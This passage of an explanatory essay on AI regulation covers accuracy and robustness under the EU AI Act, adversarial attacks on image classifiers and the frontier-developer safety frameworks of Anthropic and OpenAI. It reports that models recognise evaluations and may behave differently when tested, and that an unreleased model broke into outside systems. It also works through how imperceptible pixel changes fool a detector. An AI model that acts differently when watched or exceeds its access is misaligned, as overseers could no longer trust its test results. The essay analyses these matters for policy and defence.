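| Precision, recall | 50%, 60% | 20%, 90% |
| *F* with β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| *F* with β = 2 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| *F* with β = 3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The eager detector finds 30 more melanomas at a cost of 300 more false alarms, or ten for each extra cancer. Many doctors would accept that, but a provider that sets β at 2, thinking this puts safety first, would choose the cautious detector. Reporting precision and recall separately makes the choice easier to see, but the provider then has to decide how high each must be. The Act requires separate figures for relevant groups of people but does not explicitly require them for different measures.

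A provider measuring a melanoma detector's accuracy should use a test set that matches the people who will use the system, because melanoma looks different in different people and clinics use different cameras. But dividing the test set by sex, four age bands and six skin types produces 48 groups. If the set contains 480 melanomas, each group has ten on average, and some will have almost none. Even with 20 melanomas in a group, a detector that finds 18 of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. A provider that balances each characteristic separately may still have too few older women with dark skin to notice that the detector fails them. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, the test may also overstate accuracy, because a model may do better on patients it saw in training than on new ones.

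Setting the accuracy threshold is the choice most directly tied to the Act's word "appropriate". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that if the software replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only helps people decide whether to see their family doctor, a lower level may be enough. Anyone comparing the software with dermatologists must also decide whether it has to beat the average one or the best, and on one measure or all of them.

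A provider can make these choices after seeing the results. With several measures and test sets to try, it may well find a combination that makes its product look good. Meding, a co-author, has called the equivalent practice with fairness measures "fairness hacking". The duty to justify the choice in the file checks this only if somebody competent reads the file. A melanoma detector, as a medical device, would normally have such a reader before sale, but most hiring and credit-scoring software will not.

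### Robust in what respect, and against what

Robustness needs even more specification, because a system can be robust to one disturbance and fail under another. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, divide the question in two. A provider first has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable, which they call robustness "of what". A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision, because letting one harmful video through is worse than blocking several good ones. Software that detects shoplifters may need to keep its recall instead, if the shop can tolerate false alerts.

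The provider then has to specify which disturbances the system must withstand. A self-driving car needs protection against people who tamper with its visual input, while an epidemiologist's forecasting model probably does not. A hospital system may need to handle scans from another make of scanner or scans taken at a lower dose of radiation. Tamponi and colleagues advise identifying the relevant disturbances from the system's use, data and type of model, and then choosing tests to match. They found little help in existing standards. A technical report that the EU's standards bodies have adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do.

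The most important division is between natural disturbances, such as noise or bad weather, and deliberate ones. In a 2014 example of a deliberate disturbance, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for people to see, and a program that had recognised the panda became 99 percent confident that it was a gibbon.

The arithmetic is simplest for a detector that multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning melanoma. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel by 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, moves the total by 0.00004. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that they all lower the total:

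150,000 × 0.00004 = 6

A melanoma that scored 3 now scores −3, and the detector labels it benign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only √150,000 × 0.00004, or about 0.015, so the attacker's changes move it almost 400 times as far. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but for small changes to the input they often behave enough like one for the attack to work.

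### Training against attacks

The main defence is adversarial training. For each training photograph, the computer searches for the small change that most increases the model's error. It applies that change and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for the model settings *θ* that minimise

average over examples (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *loss*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

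where *x* is the photograph, *y* the right answer, *δ* the change and *ε* the largest change allowed. Aleksander Madry and colleagues tested this in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. An ordinary model identified 95 percent of undisturbed pictures and under 4 percent of attacked ones. After adversarial training, a model of the same design identified 87 percent and 46 percent.

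*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) gave a mathematical reason for the lost eight points. Applied to moles, its example has one strong clue that is right 95 percent of the time, and many faint ones. Suppose there are 900 faint clues, each averaging +0.1 for melanoma and −0.1 for a harmless mole, with a standard deviation of 1. Each faint clue points the right way only 54 percent of the time, but their average is right about 99.9 percent of the time, so an accurate model will rely on them.

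An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.2 turns +0.1 into −0.1, and the 900 clues together are then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The strong clue survives such a small shift. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time with or without an attack. The researchers proved that if the strong clue is right with probability *p*, any model with an error rate of *δ* on undisturbed inputs can be right on attacked ones at most

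*p* / (1 − *p*) × *δ*

of the time. With *p* at 95 percent and an error rate of 1 percent, the limit is 19 percent. No amount of engineering gets around this while the example's assumptions hold.

Accuracy and robustness conflict less in real pictures than in the example. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that, in several standard collections, pictures of different things are further apart than the attacks can move them. A model could in principle be both accurate and robust on these collections, so the losses came largely from training methods. Researchers then improved both accuracy and robustness by training larger models on far more pictures, many of them computer-generated. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had trained a model that identified about 94 percent of undisturbed CIFAR-10 pictures and 74 percent of attacked ones, under a harder test than Madry's.

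The tradeoff curve moved a long way without any legal rule requiring it. The conflict is smaller but remains, since the best ordinary models still identify more undisturbed pictures than robust models do, at over 99 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that people fail on roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures, because some attacks change what the picture shows. In 2025, Tamponi and colleagues still described the tradeoff as something that designers must manage and that some model designs handle better than others.

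The conflict between accuracy and robustness is much weaker for natural disturbances than for deliberate attacks. John Miller and colleagues reported in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that models that did better on ordinary test data usually also did better on data from new settings, though all of them lost some accuracy there. A provider can therefore often pursue both goals if it is worried about data from a new scanner, but may have to choose between them if it is worried about fraud.

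### A choice the law does not settle

Two invented models show what the choice involves. Model A gives the right answer on 95 percent of clean inputs and 50 percent of disturbed ones. Model B, which has had adversarial training, manages 87 and 70 percent. If a share *q* of inputs is disturbed, their overall accuracy is:

A: 95 − 45*q*

B: 87 − 17*q*

B is better when 28*q* is more than 8, which means when more than about 29 percent of inputs are disturbed.

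| Share of inputs disturbed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 78.5% |

Article 15 contains no such share, so a provider could defend either model. Part of the Article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. That is a stronger standard than "appropriate" and, read alone, would favour B. But the Article also requires accuracy and has no rule for when the two conflict.

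If the disturbances are natural, the provider can estimate *q* by sampling real inputs, for example by measuring the share of clinic photographs that are blurred. If they are deliberate, *q* depends partly on which model the provider sells, because fraudsters who learn that model A fails half the time have more reason to attack it than model B. An estimate made before the launch may therefore be much too low. The overall figure also treats all errors alike. Where a successful attack lets a fraudster empty someone's account, B may be the better choice even when *q* is far below 29 percent.

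Competition could push providers toward A. The Act requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and robustness that the provider tested for, so buyers should see both figures. They can compare the clean accuracy of A and B fairly easily, but the robustness figures may come from different tests, because each provider decides what counts as a disturbance. The maker of A could test it on mildly blurred photographs and honestly report a robustness figure of 90 percent.

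A common test would make the figures comparable, but providers could train for it. Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial disturbances often did not carry over to naturally occurring ones. A provider could therefore improve its robustness score with little benefit to users, much as European carmakers improved their official fuel consumption figures.

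### Abdication and the "fair enough" test

In *Fair-Enough AI*, the law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) describe this kind of lawmaking as abdication. They imagine a court choosing software to predict which defendants are dangerous to release before trial. One product is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk from Black and male defendants. A second has equal error rates across groups but makes slightly more errors overall. A third is as accurate as the first and has equal error rates like the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data. Government frameworks call for accuracy, equal treatment and privacy but don't specify which product the court should choose.

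Bambauer and Zarsky think politicians avoid explicit tradeoffs because whichever value they sacrifice has supporters, not out of bad faith. They see a problem when officials later criticise a system for neglecting one of the values. Their example is the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which criticised a lender for charging graduates of a historically Black university more. The underlying study used three fictional applicants, from Howard, New Mexico State and New York University. Entry scores at Howard and New York University differ so much that the higher price might reflect either race or expected earnings. Bambauer and Zarsky predict that such frameworks, including the AI Act, will become either "check-the-box procedures" or rules that regulators interpret after the event. They say the Act runs to 144 pages without setting minimum requirements or an order of priority.

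One proposal is that, where no law sets the priority, a system should count as "fair enough" if its developer made a conscientious and well-considered choice among the competing values and the system is not needlessly deficient in any of them.

The second condition, like the proposed duty to look for less discriminatory hiring software, would require a developer to search for better models. It would leave the choice between models A and B open if nobody could improve on either, as Bambauer and Zarsky intend.

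The first condition, that the choice be conscientious, is harder to enforce because an inspector can judge it mainly from documents. Edelman's work on American employers shows how easily documents can substitute for the conduct they describe. Bambauer and Zarsky wrote their test as a guide for companies. It would not bind a European authority, which could still decide that a carefully chosen level of accuracy was too low.

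### The case for open wording

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the risks of the Act's vagueness at length but defend it because high-risk systems differ too much to share one measure or threshold. A score that is good enough for sorting patients into a queue may be dangerous in software that sends them home. The researchers conclude that providers and authorities should address the risks when they apply the rule, by recording the reasons for each choice and training inspectors who can question those reasons.

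Their argument is convincing against writing a single number into Article 15, but less so against setting numbers for particular uses. The minimum accuracy figures for the eye-disease software IDx-DR show that this can be done. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that European committees will set such numbers, because the committees tend to avoid hard questions of value and experts seldom agree on acceptable error rates. The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the researchers found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

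Tamponi and colleagues suggest a middle course in which general standards would define shared terms, and standards for each field would identify the disturbances that matter there and the best ways to test for them. Providers could propose new tests through a public collection of methods without waiting for the committee to revise a standard. The arrangement would make gaming harder by narrowing a provider's choice of test. Experts in each field would still have to set the minimum acceptable score.

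### Private committees writing public rules

Another objection concerns who writes the standards. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies. These are private organisations, and participation requires time and money that large companies can spare more easily than charities or unions. The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the Commission's handling of the process.

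The rush to finish the standards has strengthened the complaint. In October 2025 the standards bodies decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would address comments from that consultation in the next version, after publishing the first. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that small groups of already active experts would finish the drafts. The law firm CMS noted that several committee members feared the change would undermine consensus.

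The standards bodies reply that the measure is exceptional and temporary, and that consultation stays open to all national members and stakeholders. They can also point to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which reports that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission decides whether to cite a finished standard, so an official body makes the final decision on its legal effect.

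Public access to standards is also limited, because standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling their texts. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the ones requested. The ruling makes it easier to demand access to a standard, but people still cannot read how a committee reached its compromises.

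The committee may have so little influence over how much accuracy is enough that the objection doesn't apply. Its risk management draft leaves that decision to companies, which have no public consultation process. Anyone who wants the decision made democratically would have to ask Parliament or the Commission to make more of it themselves.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different division of work in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to voters. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete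 to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

Like the regulators Hadfield and Clark propose, Europe's notified bodies are private and paid by the companies they assess. But notified bodies check products against requirements that others have written, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators would devise the requirements and methods themselves. The hope is that they would innovate, for example by developing a better robustness test that they could sell to many clients.

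A company that can choose its own regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could shop among rating agencies for the best grade. To deter leniency, the government's threat to withdraw a regulator's licence has to outweigh the extra business that leniency brings. If a lenient regulator gains €2 million a year in fees and its licence is worth €10 million, leniency is profitable as long as its yearly chance of losing the licence is below 20 percent. The threat works only if the government can detect bad results, which is difficult when, for example, a job applicant is wrongly rejected and never learns why.

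The scheme also needs the government to state a target. For self-driving cars, it could set a maximum accident rate and let the regulators work out how to reach it. For hiring software, it would have to say how many qualified applicants a system may wrongly reject, how evenly it must spread those errors, and how well it must withstand applicants who try to trick it. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to set such priorities, but Article 15 does not set them. A 2025 California bill would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, but it did not pass that year.

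## Safety thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

California did pass another law on AI developers, Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It covers companies that train frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, which the act defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, giving expert help with a biological weapon.

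The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents and, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

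California requires large frontier developers to describe, in their frameworks, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state defines catastrophic risk, but each company decides how capable a model may become before extra precautions apply, and what those precautions are. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

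The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California more closely. It leaves companies to fill in the details by requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk.

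In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A developer can show that it does so by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The code lists risks that every signatory must examine, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. But the signatories themselves "commit to specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and then use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead.

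CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a signatory must set its criteria in advance and in measurable terms, so it cannot quietly raise its tolerance for risk when a valuable model is ready for release. It can still revise its framework between releases.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, before it decides on a release |
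| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use since August 2025; the Act lets the Commission enforce the underlying duties from August 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out the American penalties, which are small. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales. New York may become stricter, because *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Both state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump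 ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### What safeguards cost

Developers that test a model for longer release it later. Blocking dangerous questions also blocks some harmless ones, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question.

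Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured the benefits and drawbacks of one safeguard. It trained classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86 to 4.4 percent, but added about 24 percent to computing costs and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A version from January 2026 added only about 1 percent to computing costs and refused about 0.05 percent of harmless requests. This is innovation in the strict sense, since the company could now have strong protection with much less expense and annoyance to users.

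When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy in February, it said that it had developed the classifiers to comply with its own safety standard, so a company rule seems to have prompted the work. All these figures come from the company, though, and it might have built the classifiers anyway to protect its reputation.

Other safeguards still require substantial computing power. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, strengthened its monitoring of models in August 2026 at a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

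### Measuring a risk that has not happened

A developer could balance safety against speed sensibly if it knew how dangerous its models were, but Anthropic says it often cannot tell. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. It also lacks a convincing argument that the risk is high, because passing such tests does not show that a beginner could make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

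Such trials can be too small to detect a real effect. Suppose 150 beginners attempt a laboratory task, half of them with a model's help, and 15 percent of the helped group succeed, compared with 10 percent of the others. With 75 people in each group, chance alone could shift that gap by about ten points in either direction. A trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

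Testing how a model behaves is harder still, because models increasingly recognise tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

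Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 percent of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 960 of 1,000 tests, only the other 40 show how it ordinarily behaves. There is a 45 percent chance that it behaves well in all 40, which would give its developer 1,000 clean results. A model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test.

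A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and the size of any change is not known. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during behavioural tests and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for its Opus 5.5 model. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company had barely estimated how those choices changed, or in which direction. Anthropic conceded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that this awareness might be more common than it believed.

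### Two thresholds for biological weapons

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The two frameworks describe similar dangers but attach different consequences to them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model gives people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat |
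| What follows | Protections at least as strong as today's, including classifiers, limits on access and security against theft | Adequate safeguards before release |
| Higher threshold | The model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people |
| What follows | Protections of at least the same strength over more kinds of use, and advice to governments | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
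| Test | No fixed test; the company argues from all its evidence | Automated tests, followed by deeper studies |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" | The company's leadership |

Neither company says how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful". They also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's higher threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 4 beginners in 100 would succeed with the tools of 2021, 6 with the models of 2023 and 9 with a new model. The new model would more than double the 2021 success rate but raise the 2023 rate by only half. A company that moves its baseline forward every few years could find that no new model adds much.

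Anthropic also plans to do less itself than it advises the industry to do. At the higher threshold, it recommends that every frontier developer withstand even well-funded, well-staffed attackers, which would probably require the fourth of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as those it already has.

OpenAI's stricter consequence has had something like a test, though over cyberattacks rather than biology. In summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into outside systems during an internal test, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around then, early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused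 its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model to reach that threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need.

OpenAI gave something up by pausing, so its framework had a practical effect. However, the break-in alone might have been enough to cause the pause, and OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework just as its model reached the top threshold of the old one.

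### Rivals enter the texts

In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The last condition prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but allows it to have only slightly stronger ones than the least careful company.

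Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

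Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety commitments. Its thresholds were ambiguous, so crossing one did not persuade anybody else to act. Governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. And one company might be unable to provide some of the planned protections alone, since RAND had described its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have betrayed the policy's purpose. An executive told *Time* more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

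The policy calls this a collective action problem. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and anyone who wants to build a weapon uses the least protected one. If two models are unprotected, protecting the third saves nobody. Each company can then truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, and all three may stay unprotected. If only one model is unprotected, it accounts for all the remaining danger. In the earlier payoff table for two firms, each firm did better by cutting, whatever its rival did. Here, a company that cares about safety would protect its model if it could trust the others to do the same.

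Anthropic's remaining promises to delay match this reasoning. It will delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. The most likely situation is that several companies are close together and some are careless, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. The reasoning fits misuse better than accidents. If a model sabotages its developer's work or attacks outside systems, the harm adds to whatever other companies' models do, so a rival's carelessness doesn't excuse it.

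The policy also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which careful companies pause while careless ones keep racing, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, which is one sign of a race to the bottom.

Anthropic had already adjusted its rules several times. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the security standard it put into effect later that month, saying that dangerous users were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model. In July 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated AI research would not apply if overall progress stayed steady, even if AI were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Some changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust that helps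 choose its directors the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Two sets of documents

The laws may encourage companies to promise less. California and New York can penalise a company for departing from its own framework, so an ambitious framework creates a legal risk, much as a candid bias audit did for employers in New York City.

Companies now publish separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for the Californian law and the European code, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Companies can keep promising more than the law demands, but breaking those extra promises would probably not break the law, and no authority enforces them.

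### Critics and the pause of November 2026

Many observers thought Anthropic had broken its word in February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some had concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that the company warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pause commitment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By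 the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The charge is strongest on incentives. Outsiders have little reason to rely on the next promise from a company that has told investors it will grow and that may drop a safety promise under pressure from rivals. But the statement addresses only one company, and OpenAI's framework already had a clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic changed its own.

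Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy at the end of the month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field and that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that a careful leader also raises other companies' standards and that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

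Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. Its policy had stated since April that it might pause even where no commitment required it. A voluntary pause is still weaker protection than a binding one, because the company can end it whenever it likes.

### Safeguards that spread

Amodei describes one way safety practices spread between AI companies. When Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

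Anthropic's February review offers some support for the idea that other companies imitated its safety framework. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies now use classifiers against biological weapons. OpenAI's timing fits this account, as it published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. Google DeepMind's fits less well, because it followed in May 2024, the same week that governments at a summit in Seoul persuaded 16 AI companies to promise such frameworks, so government pressure may have mattered as much as imitation.

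Companies have also set public goals. Anthropic undertook to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic, which both set the goal and judged the result, reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal in October 2026, three months early. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused, though it called full safety cases an aspiration.

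### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies gave outsiders access. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

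OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The rules also cover conflicts of interest and disputes.

These arrangements address a weakness of the earlier cases, where the regulator or the public saw only the firm's own figures. An evaluator who can question staff is better placed to notice if a company narrows a threshold to suit a product. That matters more when internal oversight is in doubt. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

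METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can restrict the bank. METR can only publish its findings, and each company chose its evaluators and could presumably stop inviting them. Better access does not solve the measurement problem either, because a model that can detect when it is being tested will also detect METR's tests.

### A race in promises

The two companies have moved their written commitments toward the cheaper side of the tradeoff, and both cite their rivals as a reason, which suggests a race to the bottom. But this is evidence only about their promises. Nobody has shown that either company weakened the safeguards on a model it was selling because a competitor had, and the pauses of 2026 suggest otherwise.

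It is harder to say whether the frameworks have become a box-ticking exercise. Researchers could count poisoned children in the pill bottle case and measure exhaust on the road in the diesel case. No such figures exist for a catastrophe that has not happened, and a company with poor safeguards and good luck has the same record as one with excellent safeguards.

If AI developers relaxed their safeguards to keep up with one another, some evidence would probably become public. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment it makes because of a rival, and California law requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. By contrast, the carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tanks stayed out of public view for years. An AI developer has to disclose that it has lowered its written threshold, but it can still interpret an unchanged threshold more loosely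 without telling anyone.
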